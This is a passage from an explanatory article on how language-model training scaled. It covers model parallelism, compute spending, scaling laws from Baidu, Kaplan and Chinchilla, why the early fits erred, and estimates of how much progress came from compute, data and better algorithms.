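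Data parallelism also requires the whole network to fit on one chip. In mixed precision with the usual training method, each parameter takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit value, 2 for its correction, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for two running averages that the method uses to set the size of each step. A V100 with 32 GB of memory can therefore hold at most 2 billion parameters in training, and fewer in practice because intermediate results also need space. GPT-3 would need 2.8 TB, the memory of 88 such chips, plus space for intermediate results.

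Engineers got around this by dividing the model itself, known as model parallelism. There are two main ways to do it:

- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. The software cuts each batch into small pieces so that the later chips don't have to wait for the whole batch, but some chips still stand idle at the start and end.
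- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications within a single layer. They have to exchange results at every layer, so they need very fast connections.

A single machine usually holds 8 or 16 GPUs, enough to train a model with about 20 billion parameters. A larger model has to be spread across several machines, with slower connections between them, and Villalobos and colleagues report that this takes much more engineering. A team that has done that work may as well train a model far above 20 billion parameters, which could help explain the gap in model sizes. But none of the practitioners they corresponded with named this as a major factor in their decisions.

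### Why spending could jump

Better software made larger training runs possible. Companies could afford 160-fold growth in 15 months mainly because language models had been cheap compared with their other work.

Google had far more K40s in 2016 than its language modelling team used. Another Google team ran 800 of them for 28 days that year to search automatically for good network designs, using 33 times as many chip-days as the LSTM's training. Google's production translator may have taken about 80 times as much compute as the LSTM, but that estimate is rough. Amodei and Hernandez took a published run of nine days on 96 GPUs and multiplied its compute by about 32 to allow for the production system's larger training set.

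OpenAI had a similar imbalance in 2019. Training OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, took about 6.7 × 10²² operations, according to Epoch AI's database, which is 35 times the compute for GPT-2. GPT-3 then took less than five times as much compute as OpenAI Five, so it was a much smaller step up for the company as a whole than for its language models.

Training costs were modest for a large technology company. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3. This covers only the final run, not failed attempts, smaller trial models or salaries. They also note that Microsoft gave OpenAI $500 million in cloud computing credits. Amodei and Hernandez pointed out in 2018 that most neural network computation went into running finished models, so companies owned many chips they could switch to training.

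Epoch AI suggests that 2010 to 2018 may have been a "compute overhang", in which AI experiments were small relative to the available hardware. Developers could at first scale up quickly with small GPU clusters, but beyond about 10²² operations they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the history of language models well. Language models started far below the largest AI systems, caught up around 2020, and then grew at the same rate as the others. Their pace from 2017 to 2020 was unlikely to last once they had caught up.

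### The 2020 warning and what followed

In July 2020, two months after GPT-3 appeared, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, based mainly at MIT, warned in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that this kind of growth would soon become unaffordable. They gathered 1,058 research papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and recognizing names in text. For each area, they fitted a curve relating error rates to the computing power used.

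On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the computation required rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error takes roughly 500 times as much computation. Statistical theory suggests a minimum of the fourth power, or 16 times. Thompson and colleagues extrapolated from these trends and estimated that lowering the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $100 billion, compared with about $1 million for the best system of the day. They estimated that reaching their target for English-to-French translation would cost $10¹⁵, more than the world's annual economic output.

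They did not expect anyone to spend such sums, and argued that deep learning would either have to become much more efficient or stop improving. They also noticed that most of the recent growth in compute had come from running more machines for longer, which raises the cost almost in proportion.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, counting energy and the share of the hardware's price that each training run used up. Epoch AI's dashboard now gives a factor of 3.5 a year. Costs grew more slowly than compute because each operation became cheaper, but still much too fast for an ordinary research budget.

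Companies paid for more compute despite the warning, and training compute for frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since the year it was given. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. These figures include the cost of running models for customers as well as training them. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez estimated the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year and concluded that absolute limits were far away. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI alone is now approaching that amount.

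Thompson and colleagues correctly predicted that better results would require far more compute and money. They also expected cost to limit progress soon, which proved wrong at least for language models, which were not among the five areas they studied. Their curves related computation to error rates on fixed tests, so they could not show how much a more capable general model would be worth to investors and customers. Revenue and new investment have since paid for much larger training runs.

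## Scaling laws and the prediction of loss from small models

Researchers used small models to predict a larger model's prediction loss before a company paid for a hundred times more computation. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve as data, parameters and compute increase. Extending curves fitted to small models gave predictions close to the actual losses of GPT-3 and later GPT-4. Small models were much less reliable for choosing how large a model to build for a given budget, and as a result most large models from 2020 to early 2022 were too big for their compute budgets.

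### Baidu's learning curves

At the Chinese search company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows. They covered four fields (translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition) and used about 50 years of GPU time. Their procedure was the same in each field:

1. Take a leading network design and a large dataset, shuffle the examples, and set some aside for testing.
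2. Cut the rest into subsets, called shards, each about twice as large as the one before, so that the largest has hundreds of times as much data as the smallest.
3. On the smallest shard, try networks of many sizes and keep the one with the lowest error on the test examples.
4. Move to the next shard, enlarge the candidates and search again.
5. Plot the best result for each shard against its size on logarithmic axes.

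The repeated search matters because a network of fixed size runs out of capacity. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Once the shards were large enough for the networks to beat guessing, the points for the best network on each shard fell close to a straight line in every field.

The slope of the line is the exponent in a power law. For word-level language models it was −0.0656, so the loss was proportional to *D*^(−0.0656), where *D* is the number of training words. Ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.0656), or 0.86, a cut of 14%. Halving the loss takes about 39,000 times the data, which is 2^(1/0.0656). The last two columns below show the same calculations for the other fields. "Error" means loss for the language models and the share of wrong outputs for the rest.

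| Field | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, words | −0.0656 | 14% | 39,000 times |
| Language models, characters | −0.0936 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |

Existing theory had suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that halving the error took four times or twice as much data, respectively. More data helped less in language than in the other fields.

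A 14% cut in loss is still useful. The best word-level models of the time had a loss of about 3.37 nats per word, and cutting that by 14% lowers the perplexity from 29 to 18. Halving it would put the loss below common estimates of how unpredictable English is, so the line must flatten before the data grows 39,000-fold. Hestness and colleagues expected the line to flatten but saw no sign of this in their real datasets.

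They also reported that a better network design shifts the line down without making it steeper. Their word models were LSTMs with two or four layers and recurrent highway networks, a rather different recurrent design, and all improved with more data at nearly the same rate. For character models, a different training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5% and left the slope almost unchanged. On a line with that slope, training on about 1.7 times as much data would give the same reduction, whatever the dataset's size. If this held generally, each new design would give a one-off gain, and further gains would have to come from scale. But all their language models were recurrent, and some later evidence suggests that the transformer did change the slope.

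The lines are also straight partly because the researchers expected them to be. When the word models began to drift above the line, at 10% of the One Billion Word corpus, the team took this as a sign of poor training settings and searched for better ones. Larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but tuning only the models that fall above the line tends to bias the results toward a straight line.

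### The 2019 projection and what followed

Two years later, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) used these curves to estimate how much larger datasets and models would need to be to reach error rates that experts considered desirable. Across five tasks, datasets would need to be 33 to 971 times larger and models 6.6 to 456 times larger. Word-level language models would need about 100 times the data and 23 times the parameters to reduce their loss from 3.37 nats per word to the target of 2.48, which is near an estimate of the minimum for English.

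They estimated that training would take "decades to centuries on current systems". The table compares their two language targets with GPT-3, which OpenAI completed the following year. GPT-3's text is converted using the ratios that Kaplan and colleagues measured on web pages, and its training time is calculated using the chip speed assumed in the 2019 paper.

| Model | Text | Parameters | Time on one chip |
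|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level target | 77 billion words | 24 billion | 84 years |
| Character-level target | 3.4 trillion characters | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| GPT-3 | About 210 billion words, or 1.3 trillion characters | 175 billion | About 800 years |

GPT-3 had seven times as many parameters as the word-level target and was trained on nearly three times as much text. It also had more parameters than the character-level target, but was trained on less than half as much text. The projected sizes were therefore realistic, and the estimate of centuries of training assumed a single chip. Hestness and colleagues worked out how 2,048 chips and a less compute-intensive final layer could reduce one pass through the word-level model's data to about a week. Their advice that chip designers add more support for recurrent networks soon became outdated, because the transformer was already replacing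 those networks.

Whether GPT-3 reached 2.48 nats per word on the original benchmark is unknown, because OpenAI did not report a score on it.

### Three power laws for transformers

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work from data to parameters and compute, using transformers. Their models ranged from only 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law in each resource when the other two are not limiting performance. They measured loss, *L*, in nats per token and compute, *C*, in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

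| Resource | Fitted law | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 16% | 9,100 times |
| Training tokens, *D* | *L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute, *C* | *L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 11% | 1 million times |

The first law gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and ample data, and 1.93 for one with 15 billion. *N* excludes the embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token and position) because the points fit a single line better without them.

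The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers and a similar number of parameters. The laws also held for other kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained only on web pages linked from Reddit, but as the models grew, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell along with their loss on the web pages, with a small and nearly constant gap between the two. Bigger models were therefore probably not just learning the quirks of one dataset.

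Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the laws, and said that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. But they knew the laws could not all hold indefinitely. If a developer followed their advice on spending compute, training data would grow so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. That is less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

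### The advice to build big

Training compute, *C*, is roughly 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best parameter count grows as *C*^0.73 and the number of tokens as *C*^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

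The advice looks odd next to the table, where a tenfold increase in data lowers the loss more than a tenfold increase in parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes this apparent contradiction. The explanation is that a larger model learns more from each token, so it can reach a given loss with fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, however, measured the data law without limiting compute, by training a large model on a limited dataset until it stopped improving.

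Researchers usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues also advised stopping earlier. They calculated that a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65% less compute if training stopped when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would reach with full training.

OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3. The version with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an improved BERT with 355 million parameters, because it trained on far fewer tokens.

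### How well GPT-3's loss fitted

Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling law relating loss to compute four months before OpenAI presented GPT-3. GPT-3 used about 160 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and the law predicts that such an increase lowers loss by 22% if the compute is allocated well for both models.

To check the trend, OpenAI plotted the loss of the eight GPT-3 models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with "only a slight (if any) departure", according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The largest model was more than 100 times the size of any that Kaplan and colleagues had used to fit the power law.

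This was a favourable test. The same laboratory trained both sets of models in much the same way, several people worked on both papers, and OpenAI published a plot afterwards instead of publishing a predicted loss beforehand. But the plot would have clearly shown an unexpected jump in loss at 175 billion parameters, and there was none.

### Chinchilla

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports the first clear mismatch between predicted and actual loss. It fits a power law to models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters. On many datasets, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, had a noticeably higher loss than the power law predicted. Either the power law no longer held at this size or Gopher needed more training.

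Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, settled on the second explanation. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best parameter count grew as *C*^0.50.
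- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the loss formed a valley with the best model at the bottom. The exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted one formula to all the results, which gave 0.46.

All three exponents are far below Kaplan's 0.73. With an exponent of about 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute should be used to train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. With Kaplan's exponent, the model would be 29 times larger and trained on 3.5 times as much text.

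The formula from the third method shows where the loss comes from:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the minimum loss, which even a perfect model would have. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little training. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the fitted values as *E* = 1.693, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The losses for the four models in the table below are calculated from the formula, not measured, and assume DeepMind's text and training method.

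| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.062 | 0.221 | 1.976 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.227 | 1.963 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |

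Going from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG triples the parameters but barely changes the predicted loss, because most of the avoidable loss comes from too little training data. Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher but uses over four times as much training text, which lowers the predicted loss by much more than the smaller size raises it. When DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 7.16, compared with Gopher's 7.75. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of this advantage could come from test passages in the larger training set.

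By the Chinchilla estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, over 12 times as many as GPT-3 was. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter at every model size because α and β, the exponents for parameters and data in the loss formula, are nearly equal.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt from Epoch AI, corrects the formula by refitting it to a partial reconstruction of the original data. The new fit gives a minimum loss of 1.82 and an exponent for parameters of 0.51, and it agrees better with DeepMind's other two methods.

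With the original constants, a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 45% of its compute, or about 60% with the refitted constants. As far as loss is concerned, OpenAI therefore wasted roughly half of GPT-3's training compute. That is a lot of money, but a factor of about two is small next to the 160-fold increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

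### Why the 2020 fit erred

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled this decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens, so it had hardly begun when they measured a model after 10 billion. The model's loss was therefore higher than it would have been with a schedule planned for 10 billion tokens, which made short training runs look less effective than they were.

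Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this plausible explanation accounts for very little of the discrepancy. Using over 900 training runs, they recreated the 2020 setup, corrected one thing at a time, and measured the exponent for parameters after each change. Kaplan and his colleagues had originally found an exponent of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 with an approximate correction for batch size.

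| Setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the decline in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate and batch size for each model, with no decline | 0.50 |

The final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, accounts for about 90% of the computation in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues tested, but about 10% in the larger ones. Leaving it out therefore greatly understates how much computation small models use.

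In the 2020 scaling experiments, training began with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rose from zero, that lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. The smallest models should have finished training by then, but had to continue to get past the warm-up. This inflated the amount of data that seemed best for small models, so the best amount appeared to grow slowly with compute. The batches were also so large that they left time for only a few hundred updates to the smallest models.

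Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion by another method. They used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range and, like Kaplan, left embeddings out of the parameter count. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula itself has an exponent near 0.5. In their approximation, embeddings make up half the parameters of a model with about 20 million in total, but only about 0.2% of one with 175 billion.

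Pearce and Song attribute most of the error to the counting, while Porian and colleagues find that the warm-up and the training settings also matter. Porian and colleagues are probably closer to the truth, because they trained at about the same scale as the 2020 study, while Pearce and Song's own experiments used about a thousandth of the compute.

Each of these errors is largest in small models and shrinks as models grow. A straight line fitted to the results includes this shrinkage in its slope and extends it to sizes where the errors have disappeared. The loss forecast was still roughly accurate because two of the errors nearly cancelled. The long warm-up and large batches made small models' losses too high, while leaving the final layer out of the count made their compute figures too low.

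Baidu's 2017 results had been closer to the later answer. The size of the best LSTM grew about 4.9-fold for each tenfold increase in data, which implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.41. The match may be partly luck, since Hestness and colleagues were looking for the best model for a given dataset, not for a given compute budget.

### A curve with a floor

Chinchilla also changed the shape of the predicted loss curve. Kaplan's laws are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so the predicted loss keeps falling toward zero, whereas Hoffmann's formula flattens out as the loss approaches a minimum, *E*. This explains why published exponents for compute differ so much. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys them, gives about 0.05 for nearly all straight-line fits and about 0.154 for the part of the loss above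 the minimum.

The difference matters for large models. A tenfold increase in compute from GPT-3's budget lowers the total loss by 11% on Kaplan's line but by only 3 or 4% on Hoffmann's curve, which is about 30% of the loss above that curve's minimum. The best formula is not settled. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both and usually predicts the loss of training runs it was not fitted to better than Hoffmann's does.

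OpenAI used a curve with a floor for GPT-4, and this time it made a prediction in advance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured the loss on the company's own program code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, they predicted its final loss. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate, and the plotted point for GPT-4 lies on the fitted curve.

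This is a harder test than GPT-3's because the researchers made the forecast before knowing the result and extended the curve about a hundred times further. It is also harder to check, since OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, its training compute or the constants in the formula. The team had developed training methods that behave the same way at every scale. Porian and colleagues saw why this helps when, in their experiments, only the well-tuned models followed a curve that extended reliably to a larger model.

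### What the loss leaves out

A forecast of loss estimates only how well a model will predict text on average. Kaplan and colleagues warned that steady improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in a model's abilities, just as smooth economic growth can hide the technologies behind it.

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in benchmark scores. Chinchilla's loss on WikiText-103 was only about 4% lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Its average on 62 varied BIG-bench tasks was nearly 11 points higher. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

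*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tasks, scores start to rise only once the loss falls below a certain level. To predict those scores, a developer who knows the future loss would also have to know where that level lies, and models that have not reached it give little indication. In early 2020, OpenAI's researchers could estimate from the loss curve that a model trained with GPT-3's compute would have a loss about a fifth lower than one trained with GPT-2's, but not that it would translate from French after seeing a few examples.

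## How much came from compute, data and better algorithms

Scaling laws describe what happens when a developer enlarges a model but keeps the training method the same. Between 2015 and 2022, the method also changed. Researchers replaced the LSTM with the transformer, collected better text and adjusted many smaller details, so a 2022 model would have beaten a 2015 one even with the same training compute. Several groups have estimated how much of the improvement came from these changes and how much from compute, and their estimates differ widely.

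### Compute-equivalent gain

Most of these studies express better methods in units of compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the number of times more training compute the old method would need to match it. If the old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a loss of 3 nats per token and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is fourfold. A laboratory that adopts the new method and uses ten times as much compute does as well as it would have with the old method and 40 times as much compute. Researchers call the product of the compute used and the compute-equivalent gain effective compute.

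Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. In this example the new method accounts for 38% of the growth in effective compute (log 4 divided by log 40) and the extra compute for 62%.

The example assumes the gain is the same at every budget. If the new method also improves faster as compute grows, the gain grows with the budget, so a single number is correct for only one budget. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up figures for mixtures of experts, which might have the same effect as using 1.1 times the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times in one of 10²⁵.

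### An estimate from 231 published models

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the published perplexities of 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula, which relates loss to parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and let both become more useful over time:

*L* = *A* / (*N* × *e*^(*gt*))^α + *B* / (*D* × *e*^(*ht*))^β

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are rates of improvement. The formula treats a later model as if it had more parameters and more training text than it did. Since compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, effective compute grows at the rate *g* + *h*. The team left out the formula's minimum loss because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the loss of models not used in the fit.

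In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compute efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar central estimate, 7.8 months, with a wider interval.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from better methods. Ho and colleagues compare this with roughly millionfold growth in physical compute, which would account for 58% of the growth in effective compute. The millionfold figure is a little high, since doubling every six months for nine years gives about 260,000-fold growth, but correcting it lowers physical compute's share only to 56%. From Google's LSTM of 2016 to GPT-3, the same trend implies a gain of about 70-fold from better methods, while physical compute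 grew perhaps 4,000-fold, making its share about two-thirds.

The 22,000-fold gain comes from compounding an average yearly rate, and nobody has observed one that large. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because early researchers never trained their designs with enormous amounts of compute. They also warn that some old methods work relatively well in small models and some new ones help only in large models.

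They also divided the credit for specific improvements using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. The method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and credits each with its average contribution. The table shows each factor's share of the predicted fall in perplexity. The shares may not add to 100% because of rounding.

| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better methods |
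|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 7% |

Better methods account for a smaller share in later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because compute grew faster, since they found no sign that methods improved more slowly after 2018. The share for methods is also smaller in the table than in the logarithmic split, because the table divides up perplexity and the split divides up effective compute.

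The table does not show the transformer's contribution separately, because the formula gives all models published on the same date the same efficiency. The change from an LSTM in 2016 to a transformer in 2018 therefore counts only as two years of average progress. To measure the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the loss of every transformer by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6%, equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). At the central estimate, the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the gains from better methods since 2014, or nearly two years of average progress. They did not adjust for the length of the test passages, and transformers have a larger advantage on long ones.

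### Whitfill's objection

Laboratories do not choose their compute and data at random, which can distort any estimate based on published models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year, and that the quality of a laboratory's methods may affect how much data it uses.

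The bias can go in either direction. Estimated progress in methods is too slow if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, because the formula then attributes some of the methods' effect to data. The estimate is too fast if a laboratory with better methods can lead the field without using much data, because data then looks less useful than it is. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when method quality and data size had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

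Whitfill cites the exponent for data, β, as evidence that the bias was upward in practice. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

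The ninefold correction is probably much too large. Applied to the whole trend, it would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold over nine years, less than researchers have measured in small experiments for the change from LSTMs to transformers alone. The low exponent has another possible explanation. Ho and colleagues left out the minimum loss, and a formula without a minimum fits a flattening curve only if its exponents are smaller. This shrinks the effects of time and data in the same proportion, so their ratio, which gives the rate of progress, hardly changes. Ho and colleagues did find that including a minimum made little difference to the halving time. But the general objection still holds, and Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the method and the compute themselves.

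### Testing the methods one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most components contributed little. Changing how the learning rate declines during training, for example, made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gain, 87%, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculations instead of after them. A better rule for updating the parameters added 67%, and a newer way of encoding word positions added 44%.

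The gains also overlapped. If the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 multiplied, a transformer with all four would need 3.55 times less compute than one with none, but it needed only 1.33 times less. The researchers suspect that removing a single part from a modern design does extra damage because the other parts no longer fit it. For all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, multiplying the separate effects gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Including rough figures from other studies for mixtures of experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

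Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the missing gains appeared in larger models. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and 2017-style transformers at sizes up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the part of the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 nats.

| Network | Exponent | Cut in loss above the minimum from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.067 | 14% |
| 2017-style transformer | −0.089 | 19% |
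| Modern transformer | −0.093 | 19% |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the changes since 2017 give a roughly constant gain. The LSTM improves more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the minimum, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats above it. Hestness and colleagues had found almost no difference in slope between designs, but they tested only recurrent ones.

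The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They also included the gain from dividing compute between parameters and data as DeepMind recommended with Chinchilla. This gain also depends on scale, because following the older OpenAI advice becomes less efficient as compute grows at large budgets.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
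|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or many small untested improvements could explain the difference.

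This extrapolation reaches a 2023 budget more than 10,000 times as large as any of the team's training runs, which together took three days on eight GPUs. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860-fold. The team trained on passages of only 128 tokens and found little published advice on how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

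Apple's modified LSTM slightly beat a transformer at 7 billion parameters, so a disadvantage of several hundredfold can apply, at most, to the LSTMs that researchers were using in 2017. The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than the figure of 352, because speech experiments at Amazon showed the same pattern.

### Better data against better recipes

Neither study measured the effect of better training text. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models learned more from the same text or learned from better text, and Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset.

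In 2026 researchers tested data and methods separately. They trained new models on combinations of publicly documented training recipes and public text collections, both dating from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe consisted of a network design and its training settings, and the recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The 2019 text collection was a public imitation of GPT-2's WebText. The 2025 one, UltraFineWeb, drew on far more of the web and used a trained classifier to select pages that improve a model's performance.

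Losses on different text are not comparable, so the researchers scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved them only as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

The product of the two separate gains is 44-fold, but models that combined the 2025 recipe with the 2025 text gained only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The researchers call the gains mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores need not multiply when converted into compute. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they combined improvements.

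The results also depend on the choice of tests and the small size of the models. The Pile, which includes program code, patents and court opinions, did worse than the 2019 web text, probably because such material helps little with everyday questions in English. Small models have little spare capacity, so they benefit more from the removal of poor text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, and too much filtering would mean training it on the same pages many times. The largest training run in the experiment used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

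Recipes may also matter in ways that compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure. Many changes to network design keep large training runs from breaking down or make them fit on the available chips. Such a change appears worthless in a small model that would have trained without trouble.

Most importantly, the experiment starts in 2019, when the transformer had already replaced the LSTM, so its finding that data mattered more than recipes applies only to the years after that change. For GPT-3, the data gain was probably well below 12-fold, because OpenAI had only the filtering methods of 2020.

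### Estimates for recent models

Studies of newer models tend to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, combines many tests into a single scale to compare models that were never given the same test. Its main estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. According to Epoch AI, the uncertainty ranges from twofold to 50-fold, and a simpler statistical method gives 20-fold.

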